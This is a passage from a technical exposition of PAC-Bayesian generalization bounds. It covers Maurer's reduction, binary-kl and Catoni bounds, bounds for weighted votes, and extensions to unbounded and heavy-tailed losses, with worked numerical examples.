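This calculation works only if every example counts as one error or none. If the loss can take any value in $[0,1]$, such as 0.3 on one image and 0.85 on the next, the total need not be a whole number, and its distribution depends on more than the average loss. In his 2002 report, Seeger states that McAllester's theorem covers bounded losses in general, and that the binomial version is a specialisation to 0-1 loss that can be much tighter when the training error is small.

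The tight version was already informative on real data. Seeger applied it to Gaussian process classifiers, which put the prior on functions instead of weights, and tested them on handwritten digits. The Gibbs classifiers had test errors near 2%, and the bounds were roughly 6% to 8%.

### Maurer's reduction

In 2004, Maurer, in *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem*, showed that coin flips are the worst case. Let $X_1,\dots,X_m$ be the losses of one fixed predictor on the $m$ examples. They are independent, lie in $[0,1]$ and have mean $R$. Let $F$ be any convex function of the $m$ losses, and replace each $X_i$ by a coin flip $X_i'$ that is 1 with probability $R$ and 0 otherwise. Then

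$$\mathbb{E}\left[F(X_1,\dots,X_m)\right]\le\mathbb{E}\left[F(X_1',\dots,X_m')\right].$$

To see why, suppose the observed losses are $x_1,\dots,x_m$. For each $i$, flip a coin that lands on 1 with probability $x_i$ and on 0 otherwise. The expected value of the list of outcomes is $(x_1,\dots,x_m)$. Since $F$ is convex, its value at $(x_1,\dots,x_m)$ is at most its expected value over the outcomes. When the examples are also drawn at random, coin $i$ lands on 1 with probability $\mathbb{E}[X_i]=R$, and the coins are independent because the examples are. The outcomes therefore have the same distribution as $X_1',\dots,X_m'$.

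The function in the proof, $F=e^{m\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat R\|R)}$, is convex because the empirical risk is linear in the losses, the binary kl is convex, and the exponential is convex and increasing. So the exponential moment for any loss in $[0,1]$ is at most the binomial sum above.

Maurer also evaluated that sum more carefully. The terms for $k=0$ and $k=m$ equal 1. Stirling's formula for factorials shows that each of the others is close to $\sqrt{m/(2\pi k(m-k))}$, and together they come to at most $e^{1/(12m)}\sqrt{\pi m/2}$. With 10,000 examples the whole sum is at most 127.3, where Seeger's count of terms gives 10,001. For $m\ge8$ the sum is at most $2\sqrt m$, which gives the bound in the form most later work uses. For any loss in $[0,1]$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, for all $Q$ at once,

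$$\mathrm{kl}\big(\hat R(Q)\,\|\,R(Q)\big)\le\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln\frac{2\sqrt m}{\delta}}{m}.$$

Maurer claimed only to have halved the logarithmic term, not to have extended the bound to new losses. He stated the earlier bound, with $\ln(2m/\delta)$ in the numerator and $m-1$ in the denominator, as already covering functions with values in $[0,1]$. That version follows from McAllester's method, because Hoeffding's 1963 tail bound of the form $e^{-m\,\mathrm{kl}}$ holds for averages of any variables in $[0,1]$ and converts into an exponential moment just as the bound on the squared gap did. So the restriction to 0-1 loss came only from the counting proof, not from the binary kl.

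The improvement lowers the bound on risk only slightly, but it has a larger effect on the confidence with which a given bound holds. With 10,000 examples, a bound that the earlier version guarantees with a failure probability of 1 in 100 now fails with probability below 1 in 10,000. Maurer also showed that the moment is at least $\sqrt m$ for 0-1 loss, so removing the $\sqrt m$ would take a quite different proof. Some bounds shrink or remove the resulting $\ln(2\sqrt m)$ term, but they multiply the KL divergence by a constant above 1. With 10,000 examples the term is 5.3, so at a divergence of 500, any constant above about 1.011 adds more than the term itself.

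Alquier's review, written after Maurer's note, still fixes the loss as 0-1 throughout its discussion of McAllester's, Seeger's, Maurer's and Catoni's bounds. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund, 2024) describes the same family as results for losses with a bounded range, which matches Maurer's theorem.

### Getting the risk back out

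If $c$ is the right-hand side of the bound on $\mathrm{kl}(\hat R\|R)$, then the risk $R$ is at most the largest $p$ with $\mathrm{kl}(\hat R\|p)\le c$. This $p$ has no closed formula in general, but Newton's method finds it in a few steps because the binary kl is convex and increases as $p$ rises above $\hat R$.

The running example has 10,000 examples, a divergence of 500, $\delta=0.05$ and a training loss of 0.02, so $c=(500+8.29)/10{,}000=0.0508$. Starting from 0.179, Newton's method gives 0.106, 0.0996 and 0.0995. The upper bound on the risk is about 0.10, compared with 0.18 from the 2003 theorem. The same inequality also gives a lower bound of 0.0006.

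The starting value of 0.179 comes from Pinsker's inequality, $\mathrm{kl}(q\|p)\ge2(q-p)^2$. To prove it, subtract the right side from the left and differentiate twice in $q$. The result is $1/(q(1-q))-4$, which is never negative, so the difference is convex in $q$, and its minimum is zero, at $q=p$. Applied to Maurer's bound, it gives

$$R(Q)\le\hat R(Q)+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln\frac{2\sqrt m}{\delta}}{2m}}.$$

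This is McAllester's square-root form with slightly better constants. Nearly all of the gain from 0.18 to 0.10 therefore comes from not using Pinsker's inequality. The gain depends on the training loss (same sample size, divergence and confidence):

| Training loss | 2003 theorem | Binary-kl bound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.160 | 0.050 |
| 0.02 | 0.180 | 0.100 |
| 0.1 | 0.260 | 0.221 |
| 0.3 | 0.460 | 0.456 |
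| 0.5 | 0.660 | 0.655 |

When the training loss is zero, the inversion has a closed form, $R(Q)\le1-e^{-c}$, whose right-hand side is at most $c$. The bound then shrinks like $1/m$ instead of $1/\sqrt m$. Its value of 0.050 is slightly below the 0.052 from McAllester's 1998 result for classifiers without training errors.

Dvijotham (2011), in the lecture notes *PAC-Bayes Analysis*, derives an explicit formula that keeps some of this behaviour. For $p>q$ the binary kl is at least $(p-q)^2/2p$, and solving for $p$ leads to

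$$R(Q)\le\hat R(Q)+2c+\sqrt{2\hat R(Q)\,c}.$$

The square root now contains the training loss, so it is zero when the training loss is zero. In the example the formula gives 0.167, which is tighter than Pinsker's 0.179 but much looser than the 0.0995 from exact inversion. The formula shows how the bound scales, but there is little reason to compute a numerical bound with it instead of inverting the kl exactly.

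### One theorem for any convex gap

McAllester's proof and Seeger's differ only in how they measure the gap. Germain, Lacasse and colleagues (2009), in *PAC-Bayesian Learning of Linear Classifiers*, turned this observation into a theorem. Let $D(q,p)$ be any convex function of two numbers in $[0,1]$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, for all $Q$ at once,

$$D\big(\hat R(Q),R(Q)\big)\le\frac1m\left[\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln\left(\frac1\delta\,\mathbb{E}_{S}\,\mathbb{E}_{f\sim P}\left[e^{mD(\hat R(f),R(f))}\right]\right)\right],$$

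where $\mathbb{E}_S$ is the average over training samples. The paper states the theorem for 0-1 loss, but the proof uses nothing about the loss except that both risks lie in $[0,1]$. As before, the loss matters only in the exponential moment.

Choosing $D=\mathrm{kl}$ recovers the binary-kl bound, and $D=2(q-p)^2$ recovers the square-root form. In the second case, Pinsker's and Maurer's inequalities together bound the moment by $2\sqrt m$. McAllester's tail argument used $2m-1$ instead of $2m$.

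A third choice gives the bound of Catoni (2007), in *Pac-Bayesian Supervised Classification*, a monograph that treats error rates with tools from statistical mechanics. Fix a number $C>0$ before seeing the data and take

$$D(q,p)=-\ln\left(1-p\left(1-e^{-C}\right)\right)-Cq.$$

This function is linear in the empirical risk, and its exponential moment is exactly 1 for 0-1 loss. For other losses in $[0,1]$ the moment is at most 1, by a one-line version of Maurer's argument. The curve $e^{-Cx}$ lies below the straight line joining its endpoints at $x=0$ and $x=1$, so the average of $e^{-C\ell}$ for a loss $\ell$ with mean $R$ is at most $1-R+Re^{-C}$, its value for a coin flip. No $\sqrt m$ appears, and solving for the risk gives

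$$R(Q)\le\frac{1-\exp\left(-C\hat R(Q)-\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln\frac1\delta}{m}\right)}{1-e^{-C}}.$$

$C$ is difficult to choose because nobody knows the best value before seeing the data. In the running example, the best value is 1.68, which gives a bound of 0.0989, slightly better than the binary-kl bound of 0.0995. With $C=0.5$ the bound is 0.149, and with $C=5$ it is 0.140. As Alquier explains, a union bound allows a search over a list of values fixed in advance, but adds the logarithm of the list's length to the complexity term. For ten values from 0.5 to 5, this adds $\ln10=2.3$, and the smallest bound, at $C=1.5$, is 0.0996, almost the same as the binary-kl bound.

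The near-tie follows from a proof by Germain and colleagues that, whenever the risk is at least the empirical risk, the largest value of Catoni's $D$ over all $C\ge0$ equals $\mathrm{kl}(\hat R\|R)$. Inverting the binary kl is therefore the same as using Catoni's formula with the best $C$ for the data at hand, with an extra term $\ln(2\sqrt m)$ to account for choosing $C$ from the data.

Catoni's version is easier to minimise. For a fixed $C$, the best posterior minimises $Cm\hat R(Q)+\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$. This is the Gibbs posterior, with weights proportional to $P(f)e^{-Cm\hat R(f)}$. At $C=1.68$, each extra training mistake multiplies a classifier's weight by 0.19, compared with 0.53 under McAllester's bound, so the tighter bound leads to a closer fit to the data. Germain and colleagues thought the binary-kl bound was harder to minimise because it defines the risk limit only implicitly.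 Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues later used the link between the two bounds to show that a Gibbs posterior is optimal for the binary-kl bound too.

For linear classifiers, the prior can be a Gaussian centred at zero and the posterior a Gaussian centred at the weight vector $w$, both with unit variance in every direction. The KL divergence is then $\|w\|^2/2$, so minimising Catoni's bound means minimising $C$ times a sum of smoothed training errors, plus $\|w\|^2/2$. A soft-margin support vector machine minimises the same expression with the convex hinge loss in place of the smoothed error.

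Germain and colleagues built three learning algorithms on these bounds. The first minimised the binary-kl bound with the prior centred at zero, and it generally performed much worse than the other two. The second used half the training data to find a better centre for the prior, and the third chose $C$ by cross-validation rather than by minimising the bound. Both of these were competitive with support vector machines and with AdaBoost, which builds a weighted vote of simple classifiers. Minimising a bound with an uninformed prior was evidently not a good enough learning method by itself.

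### Losses of a weighted vote

Many practical methods let the classifiers vote, with weights given by $Q$, instead of drawing one at random. If the vote is wrong on an example, classifiers with at least half of the total weight are wrong on it too, so the vote's error rate is at most twice the Gibbs predictor's. This bound is nearly useless for AdaBoost, because its individual classifiers are weak. Their Gibbs error rate is typically close to 1/2, so the bound is close to 1 even when the vote is accurate.

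*A PAC-Bayes Risk Bound for General Loss Functions* (Germain, Lacasse and colleagues, 2006) gives bounds for losses of the vote itself. Let $W$ be the total weight $Q$ gives to the classifiers that are wrong on a given example, and let $u=2W-1$, which runs from $-1$ (all correct) to 1 (all wrong). The paper's main example is the exponential loss $\frac12e^{\beta u}$, for a chosen $\beta>0$. This loss is bounded because $u$ is at most 1. The earlier theorems don't cover it because it depends on $Q$ through an exponential, so it is not an average of the losses of individual classifiers.

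Their solution was to expand the loss as a power series,

$$\frac12+\frac12\sum_{k\ge1}g_k\,u^k.$$

Let the labels $y$ and the outputs $f(x)$ be $+1$ or $-1$. Then $u$ is the average of $-y f(x)$ over $Q$, and $u^2$ is the average of $f_1(x)f_2(x)$ over two classifiers drawn independently from $Q$. In general, $u^k$ is the average of $(-y)^kf_1(x)\cdots f_k(x)$. A product of classifiers with outputs $\pm1$ also has outputs $\pm1$, so every power of $u$ is, up to constants, the 0-1 loss of a product. The whole series is then the 0-1 risk of a new Gibbs predictor, which draws a length $k$ with probability proportional to $|g_k|$ and multiplies $k$ classifiers drawn from $Q$. Seeger's type of bound applies directly to this predictor.

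The conversion loosens the bound by multiplying the gap between risk and empirical risk by $c=\sum_k|g_k|$, and the KL divergence by the average length $\bar k$ of the products. For the exponential loss, $c=e^\beta-1$ and $\bar k=\beta/(1-e^{-\beta})$. At $\beta=\ln2$ these factors are only 1 and 1.39, but at $\beta=4$ they are 53.6 and 4.07. The other worked case is a sigmoid loss, $\frac12+\frac12\tanh(\beta u)$, with $c=\tan\beta$. Its series converges only for $\beta$ below $\pi/2$, and $c$ goes to infinity as $\beta$ approaches that limit. The paper's abstract also names the logistic loss, which fits the scheme when scaled to equal 1/2 for an evenly split vote. Its series converges for $\beta$ below $\pi$.

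Germain and colleagues computed the bounds as AdaBoost ran on standard datasets, including Mushroom (8,124 examples) and Sonar (208), using half of each dataset for training and half for testing. At $\beta=\ln2$, the bound for the exponential loss stayed almost parallel to the test loss across boosting rounds. At larger $\beta$, the bound rose quickly.

This is more encouraging for the exponential loss than for the error rate. The vote's error rate is at most twice its exponential loss, but this loss is never below $\frac12e^{-\beta}$. At $\beta=\ln2$, the resulting limit on the error rate cannot fall below 1/2, however good the vote is. With the sigmoid loss at the same $\beta$, the limit cannot fall below 0.4. A much lower limit requires a larger $\beta$, but $c$ then makes the bound loose. The same group's later *From PAC-Bayes Bounds to KL Regularization* returned to the problem, using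 convex losses for the Gibbs classifier that upper-bound the vote's 0-1 loss, and derived from them training objectives penalised by the KL divergence.

### Losses with other ranges

If a loss averages over individual predictors and lies between $a$ and $b$, subtracting $a$ and dividing by $b-a$ rescales it to $[0,1]$ without a power series. Every bound above applies to the rescaled loss, and reversing the two steps gives a bound on the original risk. Germain, Lacasse and colleagues (2015) normalise this way in *Risk Bounds for the Majority Vote*, for voters that output any number between $-1$ and 1. Their linear loss is $\frac12(1-yf(x))$, so a voter that outputs 0.6 when the label is 1 has a loss of 0.2.

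Rescaling has a price: in the square-root form, the complexity term is multiplied by $b-a$, while the training loss keeps its own size. Suppose a network predicts a number between $-1$ and 1, the correct answer lies in the same interval, and the loss is the squared error, which is then at most 4. Let the average training loss be 0.08, with the sample size, divergence and confidence of the running example. The table also shows what happens if the training loss stays at 0.08 but the largest possible loss is higher:

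| Largest possible loss | 2003 theorem, rescaled | Binary-kl bound, rescaled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.72 | 0.40 |
| 8 | 1.36 | 0.63 |
| 40 | 6.49 | 2.32 |

The binary kl reduces how much a larger range loosens the bound, because a larger range makes the rescaled training loss smaller, and the binary kl gives a tighter bound when that loss is small. This tightening levels off as the rescaled loss approaches zero. Beyond that point, each further unit of range adds about 0.05 to the bound in this example, even if no training example has a loss near the maximum.

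Cross-entropy is unbounded, so rescaling extends the bounds to it only if the loss is capped. In his 2002 report, Seeger lists unbounded losses as an open problem and adds that any solution would have to restrict the data distribution, because no non-trivial guarantee is possible if the quantity to be predicted can have a huge or infinite variance on a substantial share of inputs.

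## From 2015: bounds for losses with no upper limit

Seeger wrote in 2002 that a guarantee for unbounded losses would have to restrict the data distribution. Alquier, Ridgway and Chopin (2015), in *On the properties of variational approximations of Gibbs posteriors*, gave a theorem that collects all such restrictions in one term. Fix a prior $P$ and a number $\lambda>0$ before seeing the data. With probability at least $1-\delta$, for all $Q$ at once,

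$$R(Q)\le\hat R(Q)+\frac1\lambda\left[\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln\frac1\delta+\Psi(\lambda)\right],$$

$$\Psi(\lambda)=\ln\,\mathbb{E}_{f\sim P}\,\mathbb{E}_S\left[e^{\lambda(R(f)-\hat R(f))}\right].$$

The proof first uses Markov's inequality to show that the prior average of $e^{\lambda(R(f)-\hat R(f))}$ is at most $e^{\Psi(\lambda)}/\delta$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. It then applies the change of measure with $h(f)=\lambda(R(f)-\hat R(f))$, which gives the bound for every $Q$. Neither step uses the range of the loss. If $\Psi(\lambda)$ is infinite, the theorem still holds, but it is useless because the bound is infinite.

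The other terms on the right can be computed from the training data and the two distributions, so assumptions about the loss affect the bound only through $\Psi$. Alquier and his co-authors assumed a known upper limit on $\Psi$, and called their theorem a simple variant of one of Catoni's. *PAC-Bayesian Theory Meets Bayesian Inference* (Germain, Bach and colleagues, 2016) restates the theorem with $\Psi$ itself in place of that limit.

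The proof doesn't use independence of the examples either. *Improved PAC-Bayesian Bounds for Linear Regression* (Shalaeva, Fakhrizadeh Esfahani and colleagues, 2019) applies the theorem to time series, where each input overlaps with the one before. Its limit on $\Psi$ generally stays above zero as the series gets longer, by an amount that depends on how strongly the inputs depend on one another.

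### From bounded losses to infinite variance

Write $\ell_f$ for the loss of predictor $f$ on one random example. If the examples are independent, the average over samples in $\Psi$ factorises:

$$\mathbb{E}_S\left[e^{\lambda(R(f)-\hat R(f))}\right]=\left(\mathbb{E}\left[e^{t(R(f)-\ell_f)}\right]\right)^m,\qquad t=\frac\lambda m.$$

We therefore only need to bound the exponential moment for one example. When the loss lies between $a$ and $b$, Hoeffding's lemma bounds it by $e^{t^2(b-a)^2/8}$, so $\Psi(\lambda)\le\lambda^2(b-a)^2/(8m)$. Germain and colleagues have $2m$ instead of $8m$ because their proof lets $R(f)-\ell_f$ range from $a-b$ to $b-a$, which is twice as wide as the true interval for any given $f$. In one of their experiments, with losses between 1 and 4 and $\lambda=m$, this term adds 4.5 to the bound, whereas it would add 1.125 with $8m$. Shalaeva and her co-authors use $8m$.

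Let $A=\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln\frac1\delta$, which is 503 in the running example. For a loss in $[0,1]$, the bound adds $A/\lambda+\lambda/8m$ to the training loss. This sum is smallest when $\lambda=\sqrt{8mA}$, about 6,340, where it equals $\sqrt{A/2m}=0.159$. McAllester's 2003 theorem adds 0.160, so for bounded losses the new theorem gives essentially the old result.

The next assumption replaces the range with a condition on the tail. A loss is sub-Gaussian with variance factor $s^2$ if the exponential moment is at most $e^{t^2s^2/2}$, its value for a Gaussian with variance $s^2$. A loss between $a$ and $b$ satisfies this with $s=(b-a)/2$, but many unbounded losses do too. The weaker sub-gamma condition, with an extra scale parameter $c$, allows

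$$\ln\mathbb{E}\left[e^{t(R(f)-\ell_f)}\right]\le\frac{t^2s^2}{2(1-ct)}\qquad\text{for }0<t<\frac1c,$$

which covers tails that fall off only as fast as an exponential distribution's.

Losses that are never negative need much less. A very large loss on one example makes $R(f)-\ell_f$ very negative, so it cannot make the exponential moment blow up. For $u\ge0$ and $1<p\le2$, we have $e^{-u}\le1-u+u^p/p$. Setting $u=t\ell_f$ and averaging gives

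$$\mathbb{E}\left[e^{t(R(f)-\ell_f)}\right]\le e^{t^pM_p/p},\qquad M_p\ge\mathbb{E}\left[\ell_f^{\,p}\right].$$

With $p=2$, a finite second moment already gives the exponential moment of a sub-Gaussian loss. With $p<2$ the variance of the loss may be infinite. The table shows what each assumption gives when it holds for every predictor with the same constants:

| Assumption | Limit on $\Psi(\lambda)$ | Added to the training loss at the best $\lambda$ |
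| --- | --- | --- |
| Loss between $a$ and $b$ | $\lambda^2(b-a)^2/8m$ | $(b-a)\sqrt{A/2m}$ |
| Sub-Gaussian | $\lambda^2s^2/2m$ | $s\sqrt{2A/m}$ |
| Sub-gamma | $\lambda^2s^2/2(m-c\lambda)$ | $s\sqrt{2A/m}+cA/m$ |
| Non-negative, second moment at most $M_2$ | $\lambda^2M_2/2m$ | $\sqrt{2M_2A/m}$ |
| Non-negative, $p$-th moment at most $M_p$, $1<p<2$ | $\lambda^pM_p/(p\,m^{p-1})$ | $M_p^{1/p}\left(\frac{pA}{(p-1)m}\right)^{(p-1)/p}$ |

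If $A$ stays fixed, the amounts added in the first four rows shrink like $1/\sqrt m$, and the amount in the last row shrinks more slowly when $p<2$. In the running example with $M_p=1$, the last row adds 0.32 for $p=2$, 0.53 for $p=1.5$ and 0.82 for $p=1.2$. A hundred times more data would divide these numbers by 10, 4.6 and 2.2.

The rate in the last row is the one in Aminian's *Generalization Bounds for Heavy-Tailed Losses*, which proves PAC-Bayesian and other bounds for losses with a bounded moment of order $1+\epsilon$. In *A One-Sided McDiarmid-Type Inequality for Heavy Tails via Reverse KL Tensorization* (2026), Eshima, Esposito and Paudice restate the underlying tail inequality with explicit constants, which agree with those above, and extend it from averages to other functions of the sample.

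Before these results, work on heavy tails usually replaced the average training loss with a robust estimate of the mean. Haddouche and colleagues restate one such theorem from Matthew Holland's *PAC-Bayes under potentially heavy tails* (2019). Holland divides each loss by a threshold $\tau=\sqrt{mM_2/(2\ln\frac1\delta)}$, applies a function that flattens out, and multiplies the result by $\tau$. With 10,000 examples, $M_2=1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the threshold is 41. With an example function from Haddouche and colleagues, a loss of 1 counts as 0.9999, and every loss above 58 counts as 38.5. Holland's theorem assumes known limits on the second and third moments of every predictor's loss. Eshima and colleagues point out that one-sided guarantees do not always need robust estimators. That seems right for cross-entropy, which is never negative. Robust estimates are still useful when losses can be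 very negative or the bound must hold in both directions.

A bound can be useless even when its moment assumption holds. The earlier network has a cross-entropy of 100,000 on one image in 100,000 and practically zero on the rest. Its risk is 1, but its second moment is 100,000, so the bound adds about 100.

### A separate limit for each predictor

The table needs constants that hold for every predictor in the support of the prior. Haddouche and his co-authors weakened this requirement for the range. They let the largest loss $K(f)$ depend on the predictor, as long as it does not depend on the data, and obtained

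$$\Psi(\lambda)\le\ln\mathbb{E}_{f\sim P}\left[\exp\left(\frac{\lambda^2K(f)^2}{2m}\right)\right].$$

Since the loss is non-negative, $8m$ would again be valid. Alquier et al. had noted that a prior with light enough tails can compensate for an unbounded loss. Here the prior must make large values of $K(f)$ rare enough for the average to be finite.

The worked example is linear regression with the absolute error $|w\cdot x-y|$. If inputs have length at most $B$ and labels have size at most $C$, then $K(w)=B\|w\|+C$. For a Gaussian prior centred at zero, the average is finite only if the prior's variance is below $m/(\lambda^2B^2)$.

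This limit is severe in their experiment. In ten dimensions, with coordinates between $-10$ and 10, $B^2$ is 1,000. With $\lambda=\sqrt m$ the prior variance must be below 0.001, and they use half the limit, 0.0005. They drew the true weights from a truncated Gaussian with standard deviation 5. Moving one weight from 0 to 5 adds 25,000 to the KL divergence, and so adds 250 to the bound with 10,000 examples. With $\lambda=1$ the limit on the variance is 10, and at half that limit the same move adds 2.5 to the bound. However, the other terms of the divergence are then also divided by 1 instead of 100.

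Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026), in *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds*, apply the same idea to losses that change at a limited rate with the predictor's output scores. They list cross-entropy among the unbounded losses that motivate their work. Cross-entropy equals $\ln C$ when all $C$ class scores are zero, and its gradient with respect to the scores has length at most $\sqrt2$. So if a network's score vector always has length at most $a_f$, its cross-entropy never exceeds $\ln C+\sqrt2\,a_f$.

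### Choosing λ

The best $\lambda$ depends on the KL divergence, which nobody knows before training. Two simple choices are $\lambda=m$ and $\lambda=\sqrt m$. For a loss in $[0,1]$ and a divergence that stays at 500, they add these amounts to the training loss:

| Examples | $\lambda=m$ | $\lambda=\sqrt m$ | Best $\lambda$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 0.175 | 5.03 | 0.159 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.126 | 0.503 | 0.016 |
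| 100,000,000 | 0.125 | 0.050 | 0.0016 |

The added amount never falls below 1/8 with $\lambda=m$, but goes to zero with $\lambda=\sqrt m$. In this example, though, $\lambda=\sqrt m$ gives the larger amount until the sample size exceeds 16 million, so convergence to zero is a poor guide to which choice is better at realistic sample sizes.

As with Catoni's $C$, the learner cannot train first and then insert the $\lambda$ that gives the smallest bound, because the bound for each value fails on its own set of unlucky samples. A union bound over a fixed list again lets the learner choose after training, but only from the list. For example, a list of 11 values that double from 100 to 102,400 adds $\ln11=2.4$ to $A$, and any best $\lambda$ in that range is within a factor of $\sqrt2$ of a value on the list. Missing the optimum by this factor increases the added amount by about 6%. In the running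 example the list contains 6,400, and the added amount rises only from 0.1586 to 0.1590.

Haddouche and his co-authors write $\lambda=m^\alpha$ and derive the best $\alpha$ for a given divergence. On synthetic data with ten inputs, this gave a considerably tighter bound for 0-1 loss than $\alpha=1/2$, bringing it below 10%. However, they chose $\alpha$ after choosing the posterior, and their theorem holds for an $\alpha$ fixed beforehand, so those bounds strictly need a small correction of the kind above.

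PAC-Bayes-Chernoff bounds, which Casado and co-authors published in 2024, avoid the list. Let $\Lambda_f(t)=\ln\mathbb{E}[e^{t(R(f)-\ell_f)}]$, and let $\Lambda_f^*(g)$ be the largest value of $tg-\Lambda_f(t)$ over $t\ge0$. For one fixed $f$, the chance that $R(f)-\hat R(f)$ reaches $g>0$ is at most $e^{-m\Lambda_f^*(g)}$. The method McAllester used to turn a tail bound into an exponential moment then gives

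$$\mathbb{E}_S\left[e^{(m-1)\Lambda_f^*(G)}\right]\le m,$$

where $G$ is the gap $R(f)-\hat R(f)$, or zero if the gap is negative. After Markov's inequality and the change of measure, $(m-1)$ times the average of $\Lambda_f^*(G)$ under $Q$ is at most $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln\frac m\delta$. Since $\Lambda_f^*(G)\ge tG-\Lambda_f(t)$ for every $t$,

$$R(Q)\le\hat R(Q)+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln\frac m\delta}{t(m-1)}+\frac{\mathbb{E}_{f\sim Q}[\Lambda_f(t)]}{t}$$

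holds for all $t>0$ and all $Q$ at once. The learner may now choose $t$ from the data. For a loss in $[0,1]$, the running example's added amount is 0.160, so the freedom costs almost nothing.

A second advantage is that the last term here averages over the posterior, whereas $\Psi$ averages over the prior, which includes many absurd predictors.

### Bayesian evidence as a bound

The choice $\lambda=m$ has a special meaning if the loss is the negative log-likelihood, $-\ln p(y\mid x,f)$. Summed over the training set, this loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that $f$ gives to all the labels. Hence $e^{-m\hat R(f)}$ is the likelihood of $f$, and its average over the prior,

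$$Z=\mathbb{E}_{f\sim P}\left[e^{-m\hat R(f)}\right],$$

is the marginal likelihood, or evidence. Bayes' rule gives the posterior $Q^*(f)=P(f)e^{-m\hat R(f)}/Z$.

For a given $\lambda=m$, minimising the bound over $Q$ means minimising $m\hat R(Q)+\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$, because $\Psi$ does not depend on $Q$. Writing $P(f)e^{-m\hat R(f)}$ as $ZQ^*(f)$ gives

$$m\hat R(Q)+\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)=\mathbb{E}_{f\sim Q}\left[\ln\frac{Q(f)}{P(f)e^{-m\hat R(f)}}\right]=\mathrm{KL}(Q\|Q^*)-\ln Z.$$

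The minimiser is therefore $Q^*$, the ordinary Bayesian posterior, and the minimum is $-\ln Z$. Germain and his co-authors credit earlier versions of this identity to Zhang and Grünwald, and add the explicit bound on risk. For a sub-Gaussian loss it is

$$R(Q^*)\le-\frac1m\ln(Z\delta)+\frac{s^2}2.$$

Among priors with the same $s$, the one with the highest evidence has the lowest bound. This is close to MacKay's conjecture, the starting point for McAllester's work. When comparing $L$ models, we use a union bound, which replaces $\delta$ with $\delta/L$.

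They illustrated the result by fitting polynomials of degree one to seven to 15 noisy points from a sine curve. The evidence was highest for degree three. The KL divergence rose with every degree, while the training loss fell sharply from degree two to three and only slightly afterwards. On 1,000 test points, the risk tended to rise for degrees above four. However, ranking the models by evidence gives the same order as ranking them by the bound only if $s$ is the same for all of them, and in their formula for linear regression $s^2$ grows with the number of weights.

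At $\lambda=m$, the constant $s^2/2$ does not shrink as data accumulate, because each example enters the exponential moment at $t=1$ whatever the sample size. At $\lambda=\sqrt m$, the constant becomes $s^2/(2\sqrt m)$, which tends to zero as $m$ grows. But the optimal posterior then raises the likelihood to the power $1/\sqrt m$, so 10,000 examples count for as much as 100 would under Bayes' rule.

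*Overfitting and Generalizing with (PAC) Bayesian Prediction in Noisy Binary Classification* (Zhu, Ohannessian and Srebro, 2026) shows that the problem corresponding to this constant is real for 0-1 loss, not just a weakness of the proof. The paper analyses a rule that minimises $mH(\hat R(Q))+\mu\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$, where $H$ is the entropy in bits of a coin with the given bias. At $\mu=1$ the rule is a Bayesian method that estimates the label noise from the data. If some posterior close to the prior has an error rate of 10%, this method's error rate approaches almost 28% for the worst data distributions and priors, however many examples it is given. With $\mu$ near $\sqrt m$, which corresponds to $\lambda$ near $\sqrt m$ here, the excess error goes to zero.

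These are worst cases, and a $\lambda$ proportional to $m$ can work well under further conditions, such as a Bernstein condition, which limits the variance of the excess loss to a multiple of its average. In *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory*, Wang and Yang (2026) use conditions of this type to obtain faster rates, with applications to networks with the ReLU activation function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. An integral like $Z$ determines their bound. The negative logarithm of this integral grows like a constant times $\ln m$, and the constant can be far below half the number of weights when many weight settings give the same predictions. Their analysis concerns the excess over the best achievable risk. Alquier and his co-authors note that, under their own Bernstein assumption, the bound depends on the minimal risk and so cannot be computed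 from data.

### Assumptions about an unknown distribution

The constants $s$, $c$ and $M_p$ describe the distribution that the learner is trying to learn about, and no one can compute the bound without knowing them. Germain et al.'s linear regression example is a good test because everything in it is explicit.

Inputs have 20 coordinates, each a standard Gaussian. Labels are $w^*\cdot x$ plus noise of variance 1/9, and $w^*$ has length 1/2. The prior on each weight is a Gaussian with variance $\sigma_P^2=1/100$, and the model assumes a noise variance of $\sigma^2=2$. The loss is $\frac12\ln(2\pi\sigma^2)$ plus the squared error divided by $2\sigma^2$. Their sub-gamma constants are

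$$c=\frac{\sigma_P^2}{\sigma^2}=0.005,\qquad s^2=\frac{20\,\sigma_P^2+\|w^*\|^2+\frac19(1-c)}{\sigma^2}\approx0.280.$$

The formula for $s^2$ contains the length of the true weight vector and the true noise variance. In a real problem both are unknown.

Even with these constants known, the bound is vacuous. It adds $s^2/(2(1-c))=0.1408$ to the training loss, which is at least $\frac12\ln(4\pi)=1.2655$, so it can never fall below 1.4064. From the same constants, an untrained predictor drawn from the prior has an average risk of 1.4058. The bound is this loose because a step in the derivation drops the training loss from the exponent of $\Psi$. By Jensen's inequality, what remains is at least $\lambda$ times the prior's average squared-error term. In the paper's plot, this bound was still tighter than two bounds for capped losses at sample sizes up to a million.

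The derivation also has a gap. It assumes the sub-gamma condition only on average over the prior, but then multiplies the moments of the $m$ examples as if each example had its own predictor. All the examples share one $f$, so this step requires the condition to hold for each $f$ separately. If it holds only on average, as here, then $\lambda$ itself must stay below $1/c=200$, which permits fewer than 200 examples when $\lambda=m$. Shalaeva and colleagues restate the result with the restriction $\lambda<1/c$.

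They also improve it by keeping the training loss in the exponent. For a given $w$, let $v$ be the average squared error. The sum of squared errors on the sample, divided by $v$, follows a chi-squared distribution, whose exponential moment is known exactly. For squared-error loss this gives

$$\Psi(\lambda)=\ln\mathbb{E}_{w\sim P}\left[\frac{e^{\lambda v}}{(1+2\lambda v/m)^{m/2}}\right].$$

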